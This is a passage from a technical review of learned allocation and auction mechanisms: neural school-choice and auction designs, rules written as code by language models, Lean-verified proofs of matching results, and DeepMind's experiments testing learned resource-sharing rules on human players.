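$$\alpha\,p_A\,p_B\,(v_A - v_B).$$

The order matters only when both schools are open, and then the student gets the one listed first. In the example this happens with probability 0.4 and makes a difference of 0.4, which accounts for the gap of 0.16. Repeatedly swapping adjacent entries that are in the wrong order turns any false order into the honest one, and no such swap makes the student worse off. Leaving a school out has the same effect as ranking it below "no place", an option that is always open, so the same argument applies.

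The result is also easy to see without algebra. The mechanism in effect fixes a menu of open schools for each student before using that student's list, and an honest list gets the student their favorite school on the menu. But a student's list still affects other students' menus, so friends might be able to help each other by lying, as student $C$ could under DA.

### Less envy than one old rule, less waste than the other

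Sun and Yokoo tested MenuNet on simulated markets with 10 schools and between 100 and 2,000 students. The schools had seats for 60 per cent of the students and could together exceed their targets by 5 per cent of the number of students. Training for 1,000 students took about 10 minutes on a laptop processor. A student's envy depended on how likely lower-priority students were to get a school the student would prefer to the student's own lottery. Waste was how much students would gain from places the system could still offer.

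MenuNet produced less envy than random serial dictatorship (RSD) and less waste than DA, and it distributed envy and waste more evenly than either rule. Students' average welfare was slightly lower than under both. RSD is not hard to beat on envy, because it ignores priorities, and DA is not hard to beat on waste here, because the baseline divided the extra seats equally before anyone applied, which left some empty. A weighted coin toss between rules, which Ravindranath and colleagues used, would be a more demanding comparison. A coin toss between RSD and DA would give average welfare between theirs, and therefore higher than MenuNet's. It would probably have less envy than RSD and less waste than DA, but Sun and Yokoo did not test it.

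The paper's version of RSD may also be too lenient about capacity. As described, it lets students choose any school until total enrolment reaches the total number of seats plus the slack, so a popular school could fill far beyond what the slack allows. The more even spread of envy and waste is therefore the best evidence for MenuNet so far.

### Does everybody fit?

DA never gives away more seats than a school has. MenuNet has no such guarantee, because the network sets each student's chances separately and nothing in its structure limits their total to the number of seats. Instead, the training loss penalizes the expected number of students above the schools' targets, and the penalty rises steeply once this number passes $k$. In tests, the number stayed close to $k$ but slightly exceeded it in a few markets. RegretNet, by contrast, guarantees that no item is sold twice but only penalizes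 gains from lying.

A mechanism that respects a school's capacity on average can still admit too many students in a particular draw. If 100 students each have a 0.5 chance of getting into a school with 50 seats, the expected number admitted is 50. But if the mechanism draws separately for each student, it will admit more than 50 students 46 per cent of the time. To prevent this, the mechanism has to coordinate the draws so that one student's admission makes another's less likely.

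*Designing Random Allocation Mechanisms* (Budish, Che and colleagues, 2013) gives a condition under which a table of chances can be run as a lottery over assignments. Each constraint limits the total over some set of student–school pairs. The condition is that the constraints can be sorted into two groups such that, within each group, any two sets either don't overlap or one contains the other. Any table that meets the limits on average can then be run as a lottery over assignments that each meet the limits, with everybody's chances unchanged. The proof, in the *Online Appendices for Designing Random Allocation Mechanisms* (2012), shows that the corners of the set of permitted tables contain only whole numbers, so they are actual assignments. Every other permitted table is a weighted average of corners, and the weights are the lottery's probabilities. *Best of Both Worlds* (2022) adds that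 a computer can find the lottery in polynomial time.

When the constraints overlap in other ways, there may be no such lottery. Suppose a school may take at most one student from each of three categories, and each of three applicants belongs to a different pair of these categories. If each applicant has a 0.5 chance, the expected number admitted from each category is one. But any two applicants share a category, so the school can admit only one of the three, and no lottery can give them chances that add up to 1.5. *Approximate Random Allocation Mechanisms* shows that if some limits are only goals, then under weak conditions a lottery can still meet the firm limits exactly and the goals approximately.

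Sun and Yokoo warn that MenuNet has this problem, because the limit on total overruns overlaps with the targets of individual schools. But for the slack they studied, the problem disappears if we count each school's ordinary seats separately from its extra ones. One group of constraints then gives each student one place. The other keeps each school within its ordinary seats and limits the extra seats across all schools to a total of $k$. Within each group, no two constraints overlap. If a school has 60 seats and expects 63 students, 60/63 of each student's chance of a place there counts towards the ordinary seats and the rest towards the extra ones. So whenever the expected overrun is at most $k$, a lottery exists in which the actual overrun never exceeds $k$.

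This lottery doesn't weaken the incentive proof, because each student's chances remain those that the menu and the list produced. But when the expected overrun exceeds $k$, somebody's chances have to change, and scaling down everybody's chances at an overfull school can reward a student for lying. Suppose A and B have one seat each and no slack. One student values A at 1.0 and B at 0.9, and both schools are certain to be open to them. Another student wants only A, which is also certain to be open to them. If the first student is honest, both students claim A, and scaling gives each of them a 0.5 chance of A and otherwise no place. The first student can therefore expect 0.5 from the honest list, but 0.9 from a list that puts B first. The Boston mechanism has the same weakness, since students can gain under it by avoiding popular schools.

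A repair preserves strategyproofness if it changes a student's menu without using that student's own list. Without such a repair, the authority can train the network with a smaller $k$ than it can accommodate, or add a few places. A university might be able to add places, but a hospital with a fixed number of training posts might not.

### Learning who chooses first

Serial dictatorship avoids overfilling because people choose only from what is left. *Learning Neural Strategy-Proof Matching Mechanism from Examples* (Maruo, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2024) presents NeuralSD, in which a network sets the order of choice from public facts about the participants, without receiving their preferences. Workers and firms both take turns, as in the variant of RSD that Ravindranath and colleagues used. The rule is strategyproof for both sides and Pareto efficient whatever the network has learned, because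 both properties hold for any order fixed in advance.

The network learns from examples of matchings that somebody considers good, which is useful when officials can recognise a good outcome but can't write a formula for it. Maruo and colleagues tested it on simulated markets in which people preferred partners whose public attributes resembled their own. The training examples were the outcomes of DA and of two methods that maximise a total score, one of which gives extra weight to certain workers.

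Learning the order brought small gains. With 200 workers and 200 firms, the learned order reached 91.5 per cent of the highest possible unweighted score, compared with 89.5 per cent for a random order. When the examples came from DA, 9.0 per cent of all worker–firm pairs were blocking pairs, compared with 9.4 per cent for a random order. Learning can adjust only the order in a serial dictatorship, and no order will make it reliably stable. It can also match people with partners they find unacceptable, though this did not happen in the tests.

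The incentive guarantee covers the preferences you report but not the public facts. If living in a certain district moves you up the queue, you may gain by giving a false address.

### Prices that prevent conflicts

In an auction, a menu lists bundles of items with their prices, and a bundle can include a chance of getting an item. RochetNet, by Dütting and colleagues, learns such a menu for a single bidder. The auction is strategyproof because the bidder gets the option whose value to them most exceeds its price. With several bidders, each bidder's menu can depend on the others' bids, but two bidders may choose the same item.

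*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) avoids selling the same item twice by changing prices after training. It computes each bidder's menu from the other bidders' bids. The network is trained to maximize revenue, with a penalty for selling an item twice, but a few conflicts remain. A solver then goes through a grid of possible bids. For each combination of the other bids, it adjusts the prices on the remaining bidder's menu so that, whichever bid on the grid that bidder makes, the option they prefer is still available. A solution always exists because the solver can raise prices until the bidder prefers to buy nothing.

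Unlike the scaling of school places, this repair is safe. The solver considers every bid a bidder might make, rather than the one they made, so the new prices don't depend on their own bid. Wang and colleagues point out that scaling back conflicting choices would break this independence, because what a bidder got would depend on the other bidders' choices, and those choices come from menus that depend on the first bidder's bid.

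Real bids fall between the points of the grid, so the solver leaves a margin. Wang and colleagues limit how fast the network's outputs can change. From this limit they calculate a number $d$, the most that the profit from any option can change between a bid and the nearest grid point. At each grid point, the solver makes the best available option beat every other by at least $2d$. If $u^*$ is the profit from that option at the grid point and $u_k$ the profit from another, then at any bid nearby the difference is at least

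$$(u^* - d) - (u_k + d) \ge 0.$$

The bidder's choice therefore stays the same. A small reserve of each item covers the changes in the bundles. For every possible bid, the finished auction is strategyproof and never sells more of any item than is available.

Theorists had solved only one kind of auction with several bidders and several items, in which each bidder values each of two items at one of two amounts. GemNet's revenue matched the optimum to the reported precision in six of seven versions of this auction and fell 0.001 short in the seventh. With two bidders and values of 3 or 4, it earned 7.4735 before the price changes and 7.4774, the exact optimum, after them. RegretNet, which isn't quite strategyproof, earned 7.502.

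With two bidders and five items worth between 0 and 1, GemNet earned 2.31. AMenuNet, an earlier strategyproof network limited to a narrower family of auctions, earned 2.28. RegretNet would earn 2.44 if its bidders were honest, but they have some reason to lie. Strategyproofness therefore cost at most about 5 per cent of revenue here.

The main drawback is the amount of computation required. For two bidders and two items, the grid produced 10,000 problems for the solver, and each would have taken almost three hours. Wang and colleagues skipped the problems in which the trained menus never conflicted and simplified the rest, leaving 3,527 that took about a second each. But the number of problems grows exponentially with the number of bidders and items. They handled eight bidders or ten items, but not both at once. The method also covers only bidders who want just one item or who value a set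 of items at the sum of their separate values.

### Choosing among finished outcomes

Conflicts cannot arise if the mechanism chooses among complete outcomes. *MIRT* (Elahi, Soumalias and colleagues, 2026) does this for social media feeds, where advertisers bid for clicks and the number of clicks depends on what appears around the advertisement. An advertisement for hiking boots might get more clicks just below a friend's hiking photos than higher up among other advertisements. If a higher bid moves it away from the photos, the advertiser may gain by bidding less than a click is worth.

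Their transformer, the type of network behind most language models, writes a set of candidate feeds without seeing the bids. This set is called the range. The mechanism then adds up what each feed is worth to all the advertisers and to the user, and shows the feed with the highest total. Each advertiser pays the amount by which its presence reduces the value to everybody else. The profit of advertiser $i$ when the mechanism shows feed $x$ is then

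$$\big[\text{value of } x \text{ to } i\big] + \big[\text{value of } x \text{ to everybody else}\big] - h_i,$$

where $h_i$ is the most that any feed in the range would be worth to everybody else. An advertiser's own bid can't affect $h_i$, and with an honest bid the mechanism chooses the feed that makes the rest as large as possible. In effect, every advertiser faces the same menu of feeds at different prices, and the same feed is best for all of them.

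With 10 advertisements, 18 posts and 24 slots, six of them for advertisements, there are about $10^{26}$ possible feeds. Elahi and colleagues trained the network to generate a range of between 32 and 512 feeds, the best of which would be good on average over simulated bids. On simulated users, a range of 32 feeds achieved an average total value of 32.1, and 256 feeds achieved 32.5. Two earlier networks, which take the bids as input but are not strategyproof, achieved 31.1, and advertisers could raise their profits under them by 10 per cent or more by bidding untruthfully. With 256 feeds, advertisers paid 2.76 on average, compared with 3.26 and 2.50 under the earlier networks. In these tests, strategyproofness did not reduce total value, although it sometimes reduced the platform's income.

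The restriction prevents the mechanism from building a feed around the actual bids, so the best feed may not be in the range if the bids are unusual. A larger range reduces the resulting loss, and generating 512 feeds took no longer than generating 32 because the processor handles them in parallel.

The proof also assumes that the platform's click rates are correct. If the platform underestimates how much an advertiser gains from a certain feed, that advertiser may do better with a false bid. And the proof covers only one auction at a time. If the platform retrains the network on past bids, an advertiser's bid today can influence the feeds it is offered next month, so bidding truthfully might no longer be its best strategy.

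## Allocation rules written as code by language models

Even when a neural network is strategyproof by construction, nobody can read its weights to find out why one person got a place and another did not. Two groups of researchers have tried to avoid this by having a language model write the rule as a short program. The model proposes many programs, a computer scores each on simulated cases, and the model then varies the best ones. The result is a fixed rule of perhaps twenty lines, which a person can read and sometimes prove things about.

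### Placing facilities on a line

*Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design* (Thach, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a standard problem. People live along a road that runs from 0 to 1, and a planner wants to build $K$ facilities, such as clinics. Each person wants a facility as close as possible. The planner asks people where they live and tries to keep the average distance to the nearest facility low, perhaps weighting some people more than others.

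With one facility, the planner can build at the median reported position. This is strategyproof, because somebody who lives to the left of the median can't move it by reporting a position further left, and reporting one to the right of the median can only push it away. With two facilities, any deterministic strategyproof rule will sometimes produce a total distance that exceeds the lowest possible by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of people. Designers therefore look for rules that do well on average.

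The search method, LLMMech, works as follows.

1. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, writes 16 programs, each with a short description.
2. The computer runs every program on 1,000 simulated sets of positions. In each set, every person also tries ten false positions.
3. The computer picks programs at random, favouring those with better scores, and asks the model either for something totally different from two of them or for a variation on one.
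4. The best 16 programs, old or new, go through to the next round. There are 20 rounds.

The score of a program $f$, where lower is better, is

$$q(f) = \text{average weighted distance} + \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \max_i \mathrm{rgt}_i(f) > \varepsilon\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\mathrm{rgt}_i$ is what person $i$ gains from the best of the ten lies, averaged over the 1,000 sets. Distances can't exceed 1, so a score above 1 means that the program failed the test for honesty, and the next prompt asks the model to repair it. In one version of LLMMech, the model also writes new prompts when the best programs stop improving.

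The table gives average weighted distances for five people at random positions, one with weight 5 and the others with weight 1. Percentile rules build at fixed percentiles of the reported positions. MoulinNet and RegretNet are neural networks.

| Facilities | Best percentile rule | MoulinNet | RegretNet | Generated program | Best placement, ignoring incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20283 | 0.14948 | 0.14983 | 0.14948 | 0.14948 |
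| 2 | 0.08121 | 0.05382 | 0.06320 | 0.05241 | 0.04377 |
| 3 | 0.03316 | 0.02555 | 0.03912 | 0.02085 | 0.01633 |
| 4 | 0.01704 | 0.01239 | 0.03085 | 0.00856 | 0.00473 |

For one facility, the model arrived at a weighted median, which is optimal. For more than one, the generated programs did best, though those for three and four facilities had a little measured regret. RegretNet had only 1,000 training examples in these tests, compared with the 25,000 its creators had used, but it still did worse in later tests with 25,000.

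Some of the other results look too good. Thach and colleagues usually set $\varepsilon$ to the regret that RegretNet reached in training, not to zero. In four of the twelve five-person settings with more than one facility, the best generated program matched the placement that ignores incentives to five decimal places, with measured regret between 0.00017 and 0.00404. Most likely these programs compute the best placement and do nothing to discourage lying. They passed the regret test because lies in those settings gain little on average. The test also tried only ten lies per person, and even much longer searches missed profitable lies in neural auctions. When the researchers set $\varepsilon$ to zero and drew the weights at random, the generated programs still generally did better than the alternatives.

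### A readable rule and its flaw

The program that produced the 0.05241 in the table had no measured regret. It sorts people by position and splits them into a left half and a right half, with the extra person going to the right half if the number is odd. It then builds one facility at the weighted median of each half. To find that median, it adds up the half's weights from left to right and stops at the first person who brings the sum to at least half the total.

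Thach and colleagues read the code and found a case in which a person can gain by lying about their location. Six people with weights 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 live at 0, 1/13, 10/13, 11/13, 12/13 and 1. The third person, at 10/13, reports 11.5/13.

| | Left half (weights) | Facility | Right half (weights) | Facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 0, 1/13, 10/13 (5, 5, 5) | 1/13 | 11/13, 12/13, 1 (1, 1, 1) | 12/13 |
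| False report | 0, 1/13, 11/13 (5, 5, 1) | 1/13 | 11.5/13, 12/13, 1 (5, 1, 1) | 11.5/13 |

The lie cuts the third person's distance from 2/13 to 1.5/13, and a report just above 11/13 would cut it to nearly half the original. The lie works because the third and fourth people swap sides of the dividing line. The third person's weight of 5 had no effect on the facility they would use in the left half, but in the right half it outweighs the other two people combined.

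More testing in the original setting would not have revealed this, because the rule is strategyproof there. The one heavy person outweighs everybody else in their half, so one facility always goes to the position that person reports. If at least two light people are to the left of the heavy person, the other facility goes to the leftmost of them. Otherwise it goes to the third light person from the left, who is to the right of the heavy person. A light person can't bring this second facility to their own side of the heavy person by lying. If it is already on their side, a lie can only leave it where it is, move it further away or move it to the other side.

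Thach and colleagues give a different reason. They write that the rule is strategyproof in the test setting because it always builds at the first and fourth positions from the left. It does so only if the heavy person is first or fourth. If the heavy person is third, for example, the program builds at the first and third positions. The measured cost confirms this. For five independent random positions, the program as written has an expected cost of about 0.052, close to the reported figure, while always building at the first and fourth positions would give 0.083. According to the model's own description, the program groups people by how close together they live, but the code splits the sorted list in half regardless of spacing.

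So readable code let people find a flaw that the tests had missed, and the same people then misread it.

### Repairing whatever the model writes

Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2025), in *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*, enforce strategyproofness instead of testing for it. Their language model writes only part of the mechanism, and a hand-written repair step then corrects the result. The search scores each mechanism after repair, so it favours programs that still perform well once corrected.

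One of their problems is how to return auction payments to the bidders. Suppose four people jointly own two identical items and bid for them. In the standard strategyproof auction, the two highest bidders win and each pays the third-highest bid. There is no seller to keep the payments, so the group wants to return as much as it can without ever returning more than it collected. The model writes the function $r$ that sets person $i$'s rebate $r(b_{-i})$, which must depend only on the other people's bids to keep bidding honest.

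If the rebates come to more than the payments, the obvious repair is to take the excess back from everybody as evenly as possible. Call the amount this takes from person $i$ $w_i(b_i, b_{-i})$. It depends on $i$'s own bid, so $i$ could gain by changing that bid. Liu and colleagues therefore subtract the largest amount that any bid by $i$ could have led to, which makes the final rebate

$$r(b_{-i}) - \max_{b'_i} w_i(b'_i, b_{-i}).$$

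This no longer depends on $i$'s bid. The deductions add up to at least the excess, so the group never runs a deficit, and nobody loses more than their original rebate. The repaired rule therefore has the required properties by construction, whatever function the model wrote.

With random values between 0 and 1, the group collects 0.8 on average. An existing rule, which gives each person half of the lowest bid among the others, returned 0.4935. The best program from the ordinary search returned 0.5838, and a neural network with the same repair returned 0.6254. A second search, which scored programs by how closely they imitated the network, found a readable program that returned 0.5917, about 5 per cent less than the network. In a single-item auction with two bidders with correlated values, the generated program earned 0.3857, the same as Myerson's auction, and RegretNet earned 0.3878.

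Liu and colleagues also tested whether the method could rediscover Myerson's formula for bidders with independent values. The formula ranks bidders by $v - (1-F(v))/f(v)$, where $v$ is a bidder's value, $F(v)$ is the chance of a value below $v$, and $f$ is the density. GPT-3.5 Turbo found it by trial and error after about 200 rounds. Newer models produced it within two rounds and, when asked, identified it as Myerson's. GPT-4o did this only if the prompt began by calling it an expert in mechanism design, and otherwise it also needed trial and error. Recalling a published answer is poor evidence that the method can solve an open problem. Both teams used models that are now far out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to what the method could achieve today.

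### What a proof checker adds

A proof checker would have caught the mistake about the first and fourth positions. In Lean, a popular checker, an author writes the definitions, theorem and proof as code, and a small core program checks that every step follows from earlier ones. A proof that relied on the facilities always going to those two positions would have failed. The author would also have had to state which weights the theorem covers, because the claim does not hold for all weights.

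People were checking proofs about deferred acceptance (DA) by computer before AI could help much. *A formal proof of the Sands-Sauer-Woodrow theorem using the Rocq prover* (2026) cites two examples: *Formally certified stable marriages*, which used the proof checker Coq (since renamed Rocq), and *Gale-Shapley verified*, which used the checker Isabelle. *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (2023) instead verifies a DA program itself. The program is written in Dafny, a language in which the programmer attaches conditions to the code and an automatic prover checks them. One condition requires the final matching to be stable. The proof of this uses a second condition, which must hold at each pass through the main loop, that the matching so far is stable with respect to the part of the proposers' lists already explored. The paper then applies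 the program to the placement of Portuguese teachers, which had gone badly wrong in 2004.

*EconCSLib* (Bei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) includes Lean proofs about the second-price auction, its extension to several items, Myerson's optimal auction and DA. The library has more than 1,300 theorems and lemmas in over 40,000 lines of code. The paper reports that AI has greatly reduced the work of writing such proofs, which used to be the main obstacle.

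### The falling price of proof

In *EconCSLib*, a separate project with the same name, Garg (2026) wrote none of the Lean code. An AI agent translated the definitions and theorems of published papers and wrote the proofs, sometimes working overnight without help. By July 2026 it had completed 20 papers and part of four more, in nearly a million lines.

Gale and Shapley's 1962 paper took 388 lines, because most of what it needs was already in the project's shared library. Roth's 1982 paper, which includes the theorem that no stable rule is strategyproof for both sides, took 8,931 lines, and a paper on search engines' ad auctions took 133,338. One paper uses about a week of a $200-a-month subscription. At list prices, the first 13 papers and about five unfinished ones would have cost around $16,000, or roughly $1,000 each. The agent found unstated assumptions and some true theorems with faulty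 proofs, but no fatal errors.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, by Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), describes a larger effort. It studies games between programs that can read each other's code, where the arguments refer to themselves and are easy to get wrong. In about two months, the team produced some 159,000 lines of Lean and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. The researchers designed the definitions and statements, and AI agents wrote most of the code. About 96,000 of the lines prove one step that earlier work had assumed. The team also refuted a published example by proving that a program supposed to cooperate with an unconditional cooperator in fact always defects.

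Ordinary economics papers are also beginning to come with checked proofs. The revised version of *Monotone comparative statics under dual submodularity* (2023), which includes an aggregate form of DA, has Lean counterparts for all its formal results.

### What the checker does not check

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement as written, but someone still has to check that the statement means what people think it means. Duclaux and colleagues reduce this task, in 159,000 lines, to ten definitions that a reader must trust. Garg's project puts each paper's statements in one short file for the same reason, but no human had reviewed any of the seven statements from Gale and Shapley's paper or the 29 from Roth's.

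In the meantime, Garg relies on AI for this check as well. One model translates the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics without access to the paper, and another compares the result with the original. Garg warns that these models may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the Lean code. A typical error is a formal theorem that assumes something it was supposed to prove. Bei and colleagues have people check the definitions in their library, which is slower but makes the library more trustworthy.

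Even a correctly translated property may be the wrong one to prove. The Dafny program's proof shows that its matchings are stable, but not whether people can gain by lying. A checked proof that DA is strategyproof for students would not fully cover New York's version, which limits how long students' lists can be.

The other gap is between the proof and the software that an authority runs. *The Attention Cost of Stable Matching* (2026) presents a variant of DA with proofs in Lean. The Lean definitions use real numbers with unlimited precision and cannot run on a computer, so the paper uses separate Python versions. Lean has not checked that these match the definitions. Liu and colleagues' auction code has a similar problem. Their repair requires checking that the winner would still win with every bid above the price, but the code tries only bids 0.00001 apart. If a generated rule treated one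 exact bid differently, the repair could miss it, and the auction would not be fully strategyproof.

If faulty software produces an unstable matching, an authority such as the one running the doctors' match can catch it before announcing the result. But nobody can confirm strategyproofness from one year's result, because it depends on what would have happened if people had submitted other reports.

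## Learned rules for sharing resources, tested on people

Researchers tested nearly all the learned rules described so far on simulated participants, whose preferences came from a formula. A team led by Raphael Koster at Google DeepMind tested theirs on several thousand paid volunteers, who shared out coins in online games without submitting rankings. The volunteers showed what they thought of a rule by how much they contributed under it and, in the first study, by voting.

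### An investment game with unequal players

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, put people in groups of four. In every round one player, the head, received 10 coins. The other three, the tails, each received 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the group. Each player privately decided how many coins to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a computer program called the "referee" divided it among the four.

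The team compared its learned policy with three hand-designed rules. Suppose the head has 10 coins and contributes 5, while each tail has 2 and contributes both. The fund of 11 coins grows to 17.6, and the rules divide it as follows.

| Rule | Shares | Head gets | Each tail gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | equal | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | in proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
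| Liberal egalitarian | in proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

With equal shares, a player who contributes a coin gets only 0.4 of a coin back, so each player does best by contributing nothing, and in the experiments contributions fell from round to round. Under the libertarian rule, each coin returns 1.6 coins to its contributor, whatever the others do. Contributing everything is therefore always best, a guarantee much like strategyproofness, but the head stays far ahead of the tails. The liberal egalitarian rule adjusts for the tails having fewer coins, but the head in the example contributes 5 coins and gets back only half of that. In the experiments, heads contributed less under this rule when the tails were poorer, which left less for everybody to share.

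### Training on simulated voters

Training a policy directly on people would have taken far too long. Koster and colleagues first collected pilot games from about 4,000 participants and trained neural networks to predict what a player would contribute next. These virtual players could then play any number of games. They voted for referee A over referee B with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.4\,(x_A-x_B)}},$$

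where $x_A$ is what the player received from the fund under A over ten rounds, divided by the player's endowment per round. In the pilots, this ratio had predicted people's votes best.

The policy was another network. Its inputs were each player's endowment, contribution and the ratio between them, and its outputs were four shares adding up to 1. It had no memory of earlier rounds. The team used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network according to the results of its actions, without examples of correct ones. They trained the policy to maximize the number of votes it won against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament among the three hand-designed rules and many mixtures of them.

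### The votes

New players then played ten practice rounds with equal shares and ten rounds with each of two referees, and voted for one of the referees. They then played four more paid rounds under a referee chosen at random. Each referee's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their own preference.

The learned policy won 513 of 776 votes against equal shares and 450 of 740 against the libertarian rule. Against the liberal egalitarian rule, the paper reports 951 of 1,744, or 54.5 per cent. However, the breakdown by endowment in the preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), adds up to 1,768, which makes the share 53.8 per cent. The table gives the learned policy's percentage of the vote. The last column is for a second learned policy, trained on simulated selfish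 players.

| Coins (head, tails) | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian | Against policy trained on selfish players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 56.8 | 62.2 | 43.5 | 55.4 |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 70.3 | 66.7 | 51.8 | 51.4 |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 62.8 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 66.7 |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 68.8 | 57.5 | 51.1 | 64.5 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 70.7 | 59.8 | 64.5 | 48.0 |
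| All | 66.1 | 60.8 | 53.8 | 57.2 |
| Number of votes | 776 | 740 | 1,768 | 736 |

In the most unequal games, the liberal egalitarian rule beat the learned policy by 210 votes to 162. Koster and colleagues pool these games with the next most unequal ones and report no reliable difference, but the published paper's test was one-tailed and could detect only a win for the learned policy. The virtual players were good enough to train a popular policy, but they predicted its share of the vote poorly. They predicted 51.3 per cent in the most unequal games, where it lost, and 51.9 per cent with equal endowments, where it won 64.5 per cent.

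When everybody has 10 coins, the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules are the same rule. The learned policy faced this rule in both sets of votes and won 319 of 504, or 63 per cent. Most people therefore preferred a policy with no proved properties to a rule under which contributing everything is always best. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by members of the same team, suggests a reason: the policy paid generous players more than their contributions had earned, which may have helped newcomers learn sooner that contributing pays.

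When players had unequal endowments, the policy was close to the liberal egalitarian rule, except that it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. It therefore helped poorer players but harshly penalized free riders, a combination nobody had proposed for the game.

Training on human data mattered when endowments were unequal. In those games, the policy trained on selfish players paid mostly the tails, who had three of the four votes. The heads soon stopped contributing, and even the tails ended up with less. When endowments were equal, the two learned policies did about equally well.

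Koster and colleagues also recruited 61 former players as human referees, trained them for up to an hour and paid them £2 for every vote they won. In games with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, the learned policy won 62.4 per cent of the votes. The human referees gave poorer players too little credit for contributing most of their small endowments. The referees had practised on only a few games, so the result only compares the policy with briefly trained amateurs. Players did not know which referee was human, and Koster and colleagues accept that some might have preferred a person if they had known.

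### A common pool that can run out

In the investment game, players received their endowments again each round, whatever they did. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which overuse has lasting effects. A pool starts with 200 coins. Each round, a planner divides some or all of it among four players, who keep what they like and return the rest. Returned coins grow by 40 per cent. The pool can't exceed 200 coins and never recovers if it reaches zero.

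If the planner hands out all 200 coins, the players must return 200/1.4, or about 143, to refill the pool. That lets each player keep about 14 coins a round, but a player who keeps everything gets 50 at once.

The hand-designed rules divide a pool of $R$ coins by the formula

$$e_i = w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j},$$

where $e_i$ is what player $i$ receives and $c_i$ is what $i$ returned in the previous round. With $w=1$ everybody gets the same, and with $w=0$ shares are proportional to what people returned. A mixed rule used $w=0.5$. Equal shares encourage free riding. Under proportional shares, a player who returns nothing gets nothing in the next round, so has nothing to return, and is out of the game for good.

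This time there was no voting, and the team trained the planner to maximise the total that players kept over 40 rounds. The planner could remember earlier rounds and hold coins back. It learned from virtual players based on 537 human games. Then 640 new people played in 160 groups, with 40 groups under each rule.

| Rule | Games in which the pool lasted 40 rounds | Were all four players still receiving coins? |
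|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | yes, in all of these games |
| Mixed | 30% | yes, in all of these games |
| Proportional | 60% | in none |
| Learned planner | 65% | in more than half of these games |

Groups under the learned planner kept about 150 per cent more coins than groups under the proportional rule, the best of the other three. Their coins were also divided more equally, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4. The coefficient is 0 when everybody has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything. The pool survived about equally often under both, so the planner's main advantage was that it kept more people in the game.

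### From a network to a one-line rule

Koster and colleagues plotted how unequal the planner's offers were against the size of the pool and found that it divided coins more equally when the pool was fuller. They confirmed this in simulation by giving the planner false information about the pool, which changed its offers. The planner typically gave a free rider nothing for one to five rounds and then made a generous offer. When they compared its offers with what the player returned in the rounds before and after, the link was strongest with what the player returned out of that same offer. The offers therefore seemed to serve more to encourage contributions than to reward past ones.

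The team then wrote a rule that copies the first of these habits. It uses the same formula as the hand-designed rules, but lets $w$ depend on the pool:

$$w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{k}.$$

They tried about a hundred values of $k$ on virtual players, and $k=22$ earned the most. With such a high power, the rule is almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full. A player who returned nothing in the previous round receives $wR/4$ coins:

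| Pool | $w$ | Coins for a player who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 |
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.07 |

Players can return only whole coins, so at 150 this player is effectively excluded. The others rebuild the pool, and when it is nearly full, the excluded player comes back with enough coins to contribute meaningfully. Rules with lower powers let people back in earlier, but with too few coins to contribute much.

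In a new experiment with 40 groups per rule, groups under the explicit rule and the learned planner kept similar amounts, and both kept more than groups under the proportional rule. The explicit rule produced the most equal results. The team then trained a second planner on 990 games and compared it with the explicit rule, using 80 groups for each. Players earned slightly more under this planner, but the explicit rule again produced more equal results.

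Players rated the explicit rule as fairer and easier to understand, and were keener to play under it again. However, the comparison favoured this rule because the instructions explained how it worked, while players under the learned planner read only that it aimed to make everybody as much money as possible. A fairer test would also have described in plain terms how the planner usually behaved. Still, a one-line rule has the advantage of being easy to explain, and anybody can check it for flaws, as they can with the programs that language models wrote.

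### Could players learn to exploit it?

Judging by the formula, there is one way a player could exploit the explicit rule. If everybody is returning 71 per cent and one player keeps all 50 coins, the pool drops to 150 and the rule excludes that player. If the other three then return 83 per cent of what they receive, the pool is full again after two more rounds, and the free rider can take another 50. Over each three-round cycle, the free rider averages about 17 coins a round, compared with 14 from cooperating, and the others average about 11.

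This approach fails if the other three players keep returning 71 per cent. The pool then stays at 150, each of them still gets 50 coins, and the free rider remains excluded. But exclusions under this rule tended to be short in the experiment, so groups often rebuilt the pool.

Koster and colleagues have some evidence that the learned planner still works once players have experience with it. They had 80 groups play three games in a row, half under the second planner and half under the proportional rule. Players' total takings rose from the first game to the third under the planner and fell under the proportional rule. This is encouraging, but each game averaged only about 27 rounds, and players had little information about how the planner worked. The team did not run this test with the explicit rule, whose workings players knew.

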